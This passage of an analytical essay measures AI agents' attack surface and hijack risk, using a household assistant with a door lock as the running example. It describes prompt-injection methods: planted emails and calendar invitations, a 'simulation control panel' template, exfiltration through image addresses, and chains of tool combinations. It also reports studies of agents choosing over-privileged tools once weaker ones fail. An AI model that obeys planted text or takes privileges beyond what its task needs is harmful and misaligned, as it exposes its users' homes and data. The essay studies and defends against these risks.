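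Manadhata and Wing concede that the choice of weights is subjective, and the 2007 measurements show that it can change which of two servers scores as more exposed. The team kept the order of the privileges fixed, with root above the FTP server's own account and that account above an ordinary user, and varied only the gaps between them. They did the same for access rights. With a gap of 2 between privilege levels and 17 between access levels, ProFTPD scored 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With gaps of 17 and 6, ProFTPD had the higher score, 1,785.3 to Wu-FTPD's 1,672.1, although neither server's code had changed.

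Their answer is to test a range of weights and avoid extreme ones. They recommend medium gaps between privilege levels and medium or large gaps between access levels, so that neither factor dominates the other. This advice is sensible, but it does not show that medium gaps are correct. The more useful finding is that some rankings hardly depend on the weights. Courier has 239 entry and exit points against 147 for Cyrus, and its attack surface was larger under almost every weighting the team tried. When a ranking changes within the range of weights that reasonable people would choose, the method cannot rank the two systems.

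A related objection is that people can rank privileges without knowing how far apart they are. Everyone may agree that root is worse than an ordinary account without having any idea whether it is twice or twelve times as bad, but calculating the sum requires a specific number. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing give the example of one system that has 1,000 entry points with a ratio of 1 each and another that has a single entry point with a ratio of 999. The first has the larger total, but most people would rather run it. They reply that the method is only for similar systems, whose resources have comparable ratios, so such cases should not arise.

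That is a fair reply for new versions of a file server, but it works much less well for an agent's new powers. An assistant that could read a calendar and can now unlock a house has gained a resource quite unlike its others, which is often why someone wants to assess it. A total of many small contributions and one large one can hide the large one, so an assessor should always report the highest single ratio next to the sum.

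Critics can also object that the method does not account for attackers' motives. A file server has the same attack surface whether it stores holiday photographs or payroll records. Manadhata and his co-authors regard this as an advantage, because a developer can measure a design before knowing who will attack it, and the result covers undiscovered flaws. To make this possible, they assume that every method, channel and data item has an exploitable flaw. "Effort" in the ratio refers only to access rights, not to an attacker's time, money or fear of arrest, so whether anyone would attempt an attack needs a separate estimate.

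### When any text can be an entry point

In ordinary software, receiving data is usually harmless unless the program has a bug. Howard and colleagues describe a typical worm or virus attack in three steps: the attacker hides a program inside a "carrier", such as an email, software on the victim's machine extracts it, and an "eval function" (anything that interprets code) runs it. Defenders can stop the attack by removing the eval function. Turning off macros in a word processor, for instance, does this for one type of document.

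In an agent, the language model is an interpreter for ordinary language. The calendar invitation that opened the windows in the attack by Nassi and colleagues contained sentences and needed no hidden program. An owner cannot switch off this interpreter as she would switch off macros, because the assistant has to read sentences and act on them to do its job.

Any tool that returns text an outsider can influence, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, is a direct entry point. A tool's description is another, since an attacker who can alter it may influence which tools the agent chooses. Once the text is in the model's working context, it can affect any later call. An email can therefore affect how the agent uses the lock tool, even though that tool never reads mail. Tracing such indirect routes through a file server's code was too difficult to automate in 2007. With an agent, it's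 safer to assume that anything it reads can affect anything it can do, unless something outside the model blocks the route.

The effort score has to change accordingly. Only the owner and her assistant have the formal right to open the door, but emailing the assistant requires no access rights. A tool's effort score should therefore be the effort required by the easiest route into the agent's context. The assumption that every resource is exploitable was a deliberate precaution for file servers, most of whose functions presumably had no serious flaw. It is closer to the truth for a model that can't reliably separate instructions from the material it reads, although models differ in how often they obey planted text.

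### Counting an agent's risky tools

A paper from June 2026 adapts the idea directly to agents. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, count the tools that a model can see at a given step and that could do harm. They also give a weighted version, which adds up a risk value for each visible tool:

- 0 for tools that only read or have no effect outside the agent's own working state
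- 1 for tools that make reversible changes to the user's own data, such as moving a file
- 4 for tools whose effects are irreversible, visible to outsiders or move money, such as sending an email

A high-risk action scores 4 so that it counts for more than two medium-risk ones, although 3 would have been enough. Unlike the damage-effort ratio, this score has no effort term. It also gives 4 to both sending an email and transferring funds, so it doesn't show whether the potential harm is embarrassment or bankruptcy.

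The paper proposes keeping the attack surface small by offering the model only the tool it needs next. At each step, software outside the model selects that tool based on the user's goal, so an agent asked to summarise a message is not offered the tool for sending one. If the selected tool is risky, the software withholds it until a trusted step has recorded permission, for example by confirming the recipient of an email. The platform must also refuse calls to any tool it has not offered, because hiding a tool gives no protection if the agent can still call it.

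Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 simulated tasks with about 100 tools for calendars, email and files. They attacked 80 of the tasks with three wordings of planted text each. The agent was a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction if the tool it called for was visible, so the results measure exposure and not a model's ability to resist attacks.

| Tools offered at each step | Risky tools visible (average) | Weighted score | Attacks that succeeded |
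|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26.00 | 95.00 | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 7.77 | 100% |
| Those able to run at that moment | 1.51 | 4.74 | 75% |
| The next one needed | 0.20 | 0.45 | 25% |
| The next one needed, if authorised | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0% |

The agent completed every task under all five arrangements, so shrinking the attack surface did not make it less useful here. The first two columns are poor predictors of the last. Keyword matching removed 90% of the risky tools from view but stopped no attacks. The final restriction stopped all the remaining attacks, even though it lowered the average only from 0.20 to 0.18. An attacker needs one particular tool to be available when the agent reads the planted text, and an average over many steps mostly doesn't capture that.

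The experiment has other limits. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, the risk levels and the attacks themselves. The 25% in the fourth row is the share of attacked tasks, 20 out of 80, that they built with a dangerous shortcut. They repeated the last two arrangements with seven commercial and open models, and every model gave the same 25% and 0%. This probably reflects the set-up more than the models, since the test forced a model to choose one of the offered tools wherever its provider allowed this. When the planted text could also forge the record of permission, attacks on the final arrangement again succeeded 25% of the time. For the front door, the owner's approval therefore has to come from her phone, by a route that no email can write to.

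### An inventory of what an agent may do

Scoring an attack surface requires listing it first. Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose a standard inventory for agents in *AgentRiskBOM*, named after the "bill of materials" that software companies use to list a product's components. A software bill of materials might show that an agent includes a web browser, but not that it can send email without asking. AgentRiskBOM records the agent's tools and their permissions, how far it acts on its own, what it remembers, which credentials it holds, when a person must approve an action, and which logs would let an investigator reconstruct an incident.

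Because each item has its own field, a program can compare the inventories from before and after a change. Dutta and Moharir filled in the inventory for 13 open-source agents and made 33 changes, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their software found and correctly classified all 33. This was an easy test, because each change was an edit to a field that the software was built to compare. The comparison cannot reveal a power that nobody declared, such as the ability of Anthropic's agent to pass on messages through calendar invitations. It would still catch a common failure, in which someone widens an agent's permissions and nobody responsible for its safety hears about it.

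The inventory also produces a risk score out of 100, which again depends on the choice of weights. Dutta and Moharir scored the same 13 agents with a second formula that used different weights. The two rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the two formulas gave an agent the same label, such as "Moderate" or "Elevated", only 46% of the time. Dutta and Moharir therefore recommend using the score to decide which agents to review first, not to certify any of them. The list of differences needs no weights, and it seems to me more valuable for judging a new power.

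### Scoring the assistant and the lock

The household's assistant is small enough to score by hand. The weights in the table below are all invented. Damage runs from 1 for misleading the owner to 5 for opening the house. Effort is 1 if anyone can send the necessary text and 4 if an attacker needs the password to the lock account.

| Resource | Kind | Damage / effort | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
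| Reading mail | Method | 1/1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading the calendar | Method | 1/1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opening the door | Method | 5/1 | – | 5 |
| Incoming email | Channel | 1/1 | 1 | 1 |
| Incoming invitations | Channel | 1/1 | 1 | 1 |
| Link to the lock service | Channel | 1/4 | – | 0.25 |
| Stored mail | Data | 1/1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stored calendar entries | Data | 1/1 | 1 | 1 |
| The lock's settings | Data | 1/4 | – | 0.25 |

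The attack surface grows from ⟨2, 2, 2⟩ to ⟨7, 2.25, 2.25⟩. No choice of positive weights could make it shrink, because the assistant has kept everything it had. The owner learns more from seeing that nearly all the growth comes from one tool, which scores high because an email from a stranger can reach it.

Weights begin to matter when she compares the lock with another way of letting the plumber in. The assistant could instead write to the neighbour who has the spare key and put the visit in both calendars. It would need two new tools, one for sending mail and one for editing calendars, each with a ratio of 3/1. The total for methods would be 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, compared with 7 for the lock, so the lock is safer on this measure.

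Now suppose she rates the damage from an open door at 7 instead of 5. The lock's total rises to 9, and the neighbour becomes the safer choice. She has changed one number without changing the order of the damages, since opening the door is still worse than sending mail, which is still worse than reading it. The method gives her no way to decide whether 5 or 7 is right. The totals for channels and data slightly favour the neighbour in both cases, because that plan uses connections the assistant already has.

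She can do more by changing the lock than by refining the weights. If the assistant needs her to tap her phone before it can move the bolt, an attacker must also get past her, and she might raise the effort rating from 1 to 4. The lock's contribution then falls to 5/4 = 1.25, or 7/4 = 1.75 with the higher damage rating, and the total for methods is 3.25 or 3.75, well below the 8 for the unguarded mail and calendar tools. If she required the same tap for those tools, their total would drop to 3.5, and the choice would again depend on whether she rates the damage from an open door at 5 or 7. The calculation also assumes that she reads each request before tapping, but people who get many such requests often stop reading them.

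Measuring the attack surface helps the owner list the ways things can go wrong, which is an early step in estimating the assistant's expected cost. It covers only the ways that involve an attacker, so she has to add the assistant's own mistakes to the list. The totals are not probabilities or sums of money, so going from 2 to 7 does not mean that the assistant has become three and a half times as dangerous. In the invented figures used for the baseline, its expected cost went from $3 a year to $43. The totals also leave out any extra danger from combining the calendar with the lock.

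## Why the risks of separate tools do not simply add up

The attack surface scores for the household's assistant treat each tool as a separate item. Expected harm does not work that way, because two tools can be far more dangerous together than apart, or hardly more dangerous than one of them. The interaction effect measures the difference:

I(a,b) = R(a,b) − R(a) − R(b) + R(neither)

R(a,b) is the expected harm when the agent has both tools, R(a) and R(b) are the expected harm when it has only one, and R(neither) is the expected harm when it has neither. R(neither) is added back because R(a) and R(b) both include the harm that would happen anyway, so subtracting them removes it twice. If the interaction effect is zero, the harm added by the two tools together equals the sum of the harm each would add alone.

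The table gives three invented examples in dollars a year. It leaves out the $100 from the back window and the spare key, which would cancel out.

| Tools a and b | R(neither) | R(a) | R(b) | R(a,b) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading strangers' mail; sending mail | 0 | 3 | 2 | 25 | +20 |
| Reading the calendar; opening the door | 3 | 3 | 28 | 43 | +15 |
| Two tools that open the same door | 3 | 43 | 43 | 45 | −38 |

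Reading mail again carries a 1% chance of a hijack that costs $300, so the expected harm is $3 a year. An assistant that can send mail but never sees a stranger's text may still write to the wrong person, with an expected harm of $2 a year. With both tools, the same hijack can also make the assistant forward private messages, which raises its cost to $2,300. The expected harm is then $23 from hijacks plus $2 from misdirected mail. This $25 total is $20 more than the sum of the two tools' separate risks.

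In the calendar example, the assistant already reads mail. Letting it read the calendar adds no risk by itself. Without the calendar, a lock tool adds $25 of risk, because a burglar could use a planted email to get the door opened but would have to guess when everyone is out. With the calendar, the lock tool adds $40, the figure used so far, so $15 of its risk depends on a tool that only reads.

In the last example, the combined risk of two tools is less than the sum of their separate risks. Suppose the assistant, which reads both mail and calendar, can open the door through either the lock maker's tool or a general smart-home tool. Anyone who can hijack the assistant to open the door with one tool could already have done so with the other. The second tool therefore adds only $2 of risk, from extra mistakes.

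### Why the order matters

Rearranging the definition gives the added risk of tool b for an agent that already has tool a:

R(a,b) − R(a) = [R(b) − R(neither)] + I(a,b)

The bracketed term is the risk b would add by itself, and the interaction effect is added to it. A tool therefore has no fixed marginal risk, so its maker cannot give a single figure for it. If the owner first lets the assistant read mail, reading adds $3 and sending then adds $22. If she first lets it send mail, sending adds $2 and reading then adds $23. The total is $25 in both cases, but the whole $20 interaction effect is counted under whichever tool she grants last.

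The risk removed by disconnecting a tool also depends on which tools remain. Disconnecting either mail tool removes nearly all the risk of the pair, while disconnecting one of the two lock tools saves only $2 a year. An owner who disconnects one lock tool because "opening the door is dangerous" has barely reduced that danger, since the agent can still open the door with the other.

Checking pairs of tools isn't always enough either. To steal a private file through an agent, an attacker needs a way to plant instructions, a way to reach the file and a way to send it out. If a separate tool provides each of these, every pair might pass a test for theft, and all of the risk would appear when the third tool is added. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proof by Spera that agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it when combined.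 Testing every combination is unrealistic, since 20 tools form 190 pairs and more than a million possible sets.

### What a few added skills can do

*CoSA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence on combinations. It examines skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of work with its tools. The study assumes an attacker who can add skills to an agent's collection but cannot change the existing skills, the model or the agent's permissions. Each added skill must also pass a security scan on its own.

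The study first looked for combinations that go wrong. On 60 tasks that named the skills to use, agents with the full combination broke the task's rules 41 times (68.3%), compared with 5 times (8.3%) for agents with only one of the skills. For a simple pair, the interaction effect would be about 52 percentage points (68.3 − 8.3 − 8.3 + 0) if the other skill were equally risky alone and an agent with neither never broke a rule. Each group completed 55 of the 60 tasks, so a check of completion alone would have shown no difference.

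Zheng and colleagues trace these failures to what gets lost when one skill's output becomes another's input. A limit on who may see information can disappear when a skill summarises it. A skill can convert restricted material into a format that an outgoing channel accepts. An agent can treat a recommendation as an approval, or apply an approval to a different recipient or action. In a recruiting example, each skill worked correctly, but the agent made a change that nobody had authorised. One skill assessed a candidate, another recommended a final interview, and the agent then used a third to change the candidate's official status.

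The main experiment measured the effect of additions when agents chose their own skills. It defines the increase in risk as

Δ = E[R(V ∪ A, τ) − R(V, τ)]

where V is the original collection, A is the set of added skills, τ is a task, R is the probability that the agent violates the task's policy, and E is the average over tasks. This is marginal risk with the same agent as the baseline, except that it counts all violations equally instead of weighting them by severity.

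The 288 business tasks were split equally among recruiting, finance, IT and general business. Each tested whether the agent would leak data, change records without authorisation or run unauthorised code. The original collections held between 49 and 73 skills. The attacker could add at most 5% to each, which allowed two extra skills for recruiting and three for each of the others. Five models ran every task in three agent frameworks, once with the original collection and once with the enlarged one, for a total of 4,320 runs with each version.

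Violations rose by 23.43 percentage points, from 1,513 runs (35.02%) to 2,525 (58.45%). The rate rose in all 15 combinations of model and framework, with increases ranging from 8.33 points for GPT-5.6 in OpenCode to 34.72 points for MiniMax-M3 in OpenHands. The agent's permissions had not changed, so a list of them would have looked the same before and after. Cisco's Skill Scanner, a publicly available program that can examine skills together, also gave the same number of severe alerts for both versions.

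It would be wrong to conclude that any two or three new skills make an agent this much worse. Zheng and colleagues designed the additions to combine badly, and their control runs in the OpenClaw framework show how much that matters:

| Skills added in OpenClaw | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 31.94% |
| Ordinary skills, picked at random | 26.39% |
| Skills designed to combine badly, picked at random | 43.40% |
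| Skills designed to combine badly, picked for coverage | 54.24% |

Adding ordinary skills lowered the violation rate by more than five points. Unless those skills also make an agent safer when installed alone, this is a negative interaction effect in real software. The skills may have lowered the rate by giving the agents a harmless way to do some of the work. However, the study drew only one random sample, and another might have shown an increase.

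The increase in violations was almost unrelated to how often agents opened an added skill (a correlation of 0.058). Usage logs would therefore be a poor way to find dangerous skills.

Each task ran only once per condition. Chance can't plausibly explain 1,012 extra violations, but it makes the finer breakdowns unreliable, because one run moves the rate of a 24-task group by about four points. A language model judged which runs were violations. Another model, GPT-5, looked for a chain of skills that could explain each of the 1,162 runs that went from compliant to violating, and all 1,162 ended up with a qualifying chain that included an added skill. That success rate is too high to be convincing. Another 150 runs went from violating to compliant, so some of the 1,162 changes were presumably chance as well.

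The study also tested a guard that intervenes before an agent sends information, changes a record or runs code. It checks whether the information may go to that recipient and whether someone has approved that exact action. On recruiting tasks in OpenClaw, the number of runs with violations fell from 235 of 360 (65.28%) to 24 (6.67%) with the guard. On comparable tasks where the agent had the approvals it needed, the share completed within the rules fell only slightly, from 66.67% to 65.00%.

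Blocking explains only part of that fall. The guard stopped a harmful action in 115 runs, but in another 221 the agent never reached an effective harmful action. Qwen3.6 went from 40 violations in 72 runs to none, yet the guard blocked only two of its runs. A more cautious measure counts only the 139 runs in which a harmful action came up, and the guard stopped 115 of those, or 83%. Nobody has shown that it works as well in the other three domains or the other two frameworks.

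### How common the pieces are

An attacker may not need to add anything if the tools people already install can form a harmful chain. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers for the three stages of data theft described above. A language model and human reviewers read the tools' descriptions and identified 5,666 as potentially risky. The team then ran the tools and confirmed that 1,062, or 8.7% of the total, could perform at least one stage.

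| Stage of data theft | Tools | Servers with such a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Take in text from outside | 487 | 128 |
| Reach private data | 406 | 155 |
| Send data out | 190 | 96 |
| At least one stage | 1,062 | 370 |
| All three stages | 2 | 2 |

The confirmed count is probably too low. About 30% of the servers needed accounts that were hard to obtain, and others needed elaborate set-ups or did not run reliably. (The published breakdown of servers also adds up to 368 instead of 370.)

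Only two servers in 1,360 can supply a whole chain, so a reviewer who checks servers one at a time will pass nearly all of them. But people install several. If someone picked servers at random, the survey's breakdown implies these chances of holding all three stages:

| Servers installed | Chance of a complete chain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 20 | 60% |

Adding up ten separate risks of 0.15% would give 1.5%, about a fourteenth of the true combined risk. Real users don't pick tools at random. Someone who wants an office assistant will probably choose mail, files and web search together, and so reach a complete chain sooner.

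A theft can fail even when the chain is complete. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains, mostly from popular tools, and attacked each ten times in the coding program Cursor, with confirmation steps switched off. Nine chains worked at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded, and only three chains worked more than half the time. The chain that always failed joined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. The researchers concluded that models are harder to lead through tools with so little in common.

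The choice of model mattered even more. With one fixed chain, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every attack, while attacks on DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually succeeded. All four models date from 2025, so this result is better evidence that models differ than of how any current product would behave.

Counting risky combinations of abilities can also overstate the danger. Wang and colleagues took 651 skills from a public registry that had each passed a policy check, and paired them in every possible way. Of the 211,575 pairs, 22.25% had a forbidden combination of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. They detected these abilities by matching patterns in each skill's text and code, which can mistake a passing mention for a real function. After a person reviewed a sample of 200 flagged combinations, an estimated 18.2% of all flagged combinations were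 real risks. By that estimate, probably about 4% of all pairs are truly risky, and no more than about 7%. Even at 4%, this one registry would contain more than 8,000 risky pairs, and checking each skill separately would catch none of them.

Other results from the same study suggest that the combination of skills is not always to blame. Six models were asked to download and run an outside program, and only the installed skills varied. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, in 11 with a pair that formed a forbidden combination, and in 12 with an unrelated pair. Wang and colleagues conclude that the installed skills determine what an agent can reach, and the model determines whether it uses that access. But the harmful request came openly from the user, so the experiment could not show how removing a tool protects against a hijacker. Even a fully compliant model can't send a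 file without some means of sending it.

### Two rules against dangerous combinations

Since nobody can test a million sets of tools, practitioners have proposed rules that sort tools by what they contribute to an attack. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three contributions in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He advises people who connect their own tools never to let one agent have all three. External communication includes loading an image from a website, because the request can carry stolen data in the image's address. He points out that a company can close such a route in its own product, but cannot protect a customer who then connects the product to somebody else's tools.

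Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the idea beyond theft. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

If an agent needs all three properties, a person must approve its actions or some other reliable check must validate them. Meta gives the example of an email assistant. A developer could limit it to mail from trusted senders (removing A), run it in a test environment with no real data (removing B), or let it write to untrusted recipients only after a person has read the draft (restricting C). An agent can also change its properties during a session. It might browse the web first and then open internal files, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate before opening them.

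Both rules imply that risks interact, with most of the risk appearing when the last ingredient is added. They are also easy to apply because they need no probabilities. The front door example shows where the rules differ and what they miss.

| Assistant | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all mail and can send mail | Forbidden | Needs supervision |
| Reads all mail and the calendar, opens the door, cannot send anything | Allowed | Needs supervision |
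| Reads only couriers' messages, opens the door, sees no private data | Allowed | Depends on whether the lock is "sensitive" |
| Reads only calendar entries the owner typed, opens the door | Allowed | Allowed |

The trifecta does not apply to the household's plan. An assistant that can move a door bolt but cannot send messages can't pass data to a thief, but it might let a burglar in. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledged that his trifecta covers only data theft and praised Meta's rule for including changes of state.

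Willison then found a gap in Meta's rule, which had labelled every combination of two properties "safe". He objected that an agent with A and C, which reads untrusted text and can change things, can do harm without any private data. An assistant that reads only couriers' messages and controls the door is a clear example, because anyone can pretend to be a courier. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, as in a sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

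Ayzenberg's reading saves the rule but changes what it requires. If a lock is a sensitive system, the power to open it supplies both B and C, and untrusted text is the only ingredient left to add. For any actuator that matters, the Rule of Two then becomes a single requirement that untrusted text not reach the agent unless someone approves what the agent does. That is good advice for a front door, but it depends on recognizing which systems are sensitive, and the person deciding may not think of a calendar as sensitive until an agent uses it to pass on messages.

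Neither rule covers the last assistant in the table. No stranger can write to it, so it is allowed to open the door without supervision, but it can still misread a rescheduled visit and unlock the house on the wrong day. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) calls such a system an inadvertent adversary, an agent that combines its tools harmfully while trying to finish a legitimate task. Meta says its rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

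The rules also depend on how many kinds of power an agent has, but not on how much of each. The owner could give this last assistant access to the garage, the alarm and her bank account, and it would still satisfy the Rule of Two because it would have only properties B and C. Yet each addition would increase the harm a misread calendar entry could cause.

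## How often agents misuse the powers they hold

An owner can follow a rule like Meta's and keep strangers' text away from her lock without estimating any probabilities. But to calculate ΔR, she needs to know how likely the assistant is to misuse the lock in a given year, and published tests do not measure that directly. Tests of hijacking measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks in which the harmful action happens. Tests without an attacker measure the share of tasks in which the agent does something nobody authorised. To convert either rate into a yearly probability, she also needs to know how many attacks will reach the assistant or how many tasks it will do that year.

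### A competition to hijack agents

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 models. Participants made about 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

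Each scenario began partway through an ordinary task. In one, a user had asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wrote the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attack succeeded if the assistant marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. Other scenarios involved health care, finance and home automation. In one published attack, the attacker orders the agent to operate a garage door before doing anything else and threatens it with "TERMINATION" if it fails.

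| Type of access | Scenarios | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Calling tools | 18 | 4.82% |
| Operating a computer by mouse and keyboard | 8 | 3.13% |
| Writing and running code | 15 | 2.51% |

The choice of model mattered more than the type of access. Attacks on computer use succeeded 16.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. Both models resisted attacks better when calling tools (8.9% and 0.6%), although tool calling was the most vulnerable setting on average. The average for tool-calling agents is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a particular agent.

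These attackers had advantages that a real-world attacker would lack. They could read the whole conversation, knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, and could see how the agent responded before trying again. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

For a front door, though, the headline rates are too low in one respect, because most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened. A burglar who is already inside has little reason to care what the assistant tells the owner. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate, while the more robust models did so in 1% to 3%.

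### What newer models' safety reports show

The models in the competition date from 2025. For newer models, the best public figures come from system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with their models. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, has turned successful attacks from its contests into a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report results on this benchmark. The figures below give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged across scenarios.

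| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The improvement since 2025 is probably real, but the table doesn't reliably rank the models. The two companies tested their models with different safeguards and against slightly different sets of attacks (1,804 for Anthropic and 1,810 for OpenAI). Models that contestants have attacked directly also tend to do worse, because the benchmark contains attacks tailored to them. Anthropic leaves such models out of its comparison.

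The benchmark also changes over time. In July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. By September, the figure for the same model was 4.8%, because Gray Swan's newer attacks had made the test harder. Differences between old and new model cards could therefore come from changes in the test rather than in the models.

A fixed set of attacks also says little about an attacker who adapts. Anthropic therefore uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. In the coding and computer-use tests, Shade had trained on the test scenarios themselves and made 200 attempts at each. The browser test instead made ten attempts per scenario with attacks developed against an older Claude model. The results for Fable 5.1 were:

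| Type of access | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older version of Shade | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

Coding is the most vulnerable type of access here, although it was the most resistant in the competition. In Fable 5.1's own results on the Gray Swan benchmark, coding was again less vulnerable than computer use, with rates of 4.1% for computer use after 15 attempts, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool calling. No type of access is reliably safer than another, so the rate for one kind of tool is a poor guide to the rate for a different kind.

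Most of the successful attacks in coding involved another safeguard, a classifier that passes requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when it suspects they involve dangerous cybersecurity work. With the stronger version of Shade, every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. The safeguard against cybersecurity misuse thus seems to have made the agent easier to hijack.

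Digital Applied (2026) reports a success rate of 0.41% for the earlier Fable 5 in coding, taken from the model's June card. The September card gives 9.70% for the same model. The later tests included the hand-over for the first time, which helps to explain the increase. The higher figure is more useful to customers because they get the hand-over as well as the model.

These figures already describe an earlier version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor in November.

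### Why a low rate per attempt is not a low risk

If each attack succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For the most robust model in the competition, p, the chance that a single attack succeeds, was 0.5%. The chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. With 1,000 attacks, it is over 99%. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so a defence that stops 199 out of 200 attacks may still not be enough for an agent that anyone can email.

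The household's invented 1% yearly chance of a hijack corresponds to two planted emails a year, each with a 0.5% chance of success. If the assistant ran on the weakest model in the competition, each email would have an 8.5% chance, and the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.915², or 16%.

Real attempts are not independent, however, partly because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. Suppose an agent does ten kinds of task. Attacks on one kind succeed 5% of the time, and attacks on the other nine never do. The average rate is 0.5%, so the formula again predicts a 39% chance of a break-in after 100 attempts. In fact, 100 attempts on the vulnerable task have a 99.4% chance of at least one success, and the other tasks have no chance, so the average across the ten is 9.9%. Whenever success rates differ between tasks, putting their average into the formula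 overstates the average chance of a break-in.

Published results also show that attacks don't succeed independently of one another. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one breach was 78.6% after 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have passed 99% by the 24th. In Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1, all 29 successful attacks fell in ten of the 110 scenarios. If they had been independent, they would have been spread across about 26.

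This is only partly reassuring, because weak spots persist. If the household's routine includes the one vulnerable kind of task, the 9.9% average far understates the household's risk, and repeated attempts will succeed.

The formula also keeps p fixed, although attackers learn. In the competition, successes against several models came faster for a while, perhaps because someone had found a strategy that others could reuse. Using one template with small changes, attackers told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, and this worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A better attacker can also make a large difference, since the stronger of the two versions of Shade raised the success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9% to 57% in the same 40 scenarios.

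Successful attacks can then spread to other people's agents. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already worked against a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model. An untested email has about a 0.5% chance of fooling a Claude Opus 4.5 agent, but once it has fooled one, its chance of fooling an identical agent in the same situation is about 50%, roughly a hundred times higher. The attacks that fooled Opus also worked on every other model in the competition, 44% to 81% of the time. A company with thousands of customers will therefore probably see long quiet periods followed by many break-ins at once.

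Defenders can respond in the meantime, because repeated attempts are more likely to be noticed, and a maker that sees an attack may be able to block it for all its customers. The formula works best as a rough check on whether a small rate is small enough, with p taken from a test against a strong attacker on tasks like those the agent will do.

### Reaching for a stronger tool

An agent can also misuse its powers when nobody is attacking it. One way is over-privileged tool use, or choosing a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do the task. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models for this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools, any of which could complete the task. Three had modest privileges, and three had more than the task needed, such as the ability to write directly to a database and skip its checks.

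The test also made the weaker tools fail temporarily, with connection errors and similar faults unrelated to permissions. It counted an agent as over-privileged if it used a stronger tool before trying all the weaker ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached 64.9%. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Models chose stronger tools much more often after weaker ones failed. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool first in only five scenarios, but switched to one after trying a single weaker tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. Models were most likely to choose tools that gave them administrator-level authority or bypassed a safety check. They were less likely to choose tools that affected more people or systems than the task required.

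In the household case, the weaker tool might open the door for one minute, and the stronger one might unlock it until further notice. If the plumber is waiting outside and an ordinary outage makes the weaker tool return a connection error, the assistant may well use the stronger one. The plumber gets in, so nobody notices anything wrong, but the door stays unlocked and a burglar could get in too.

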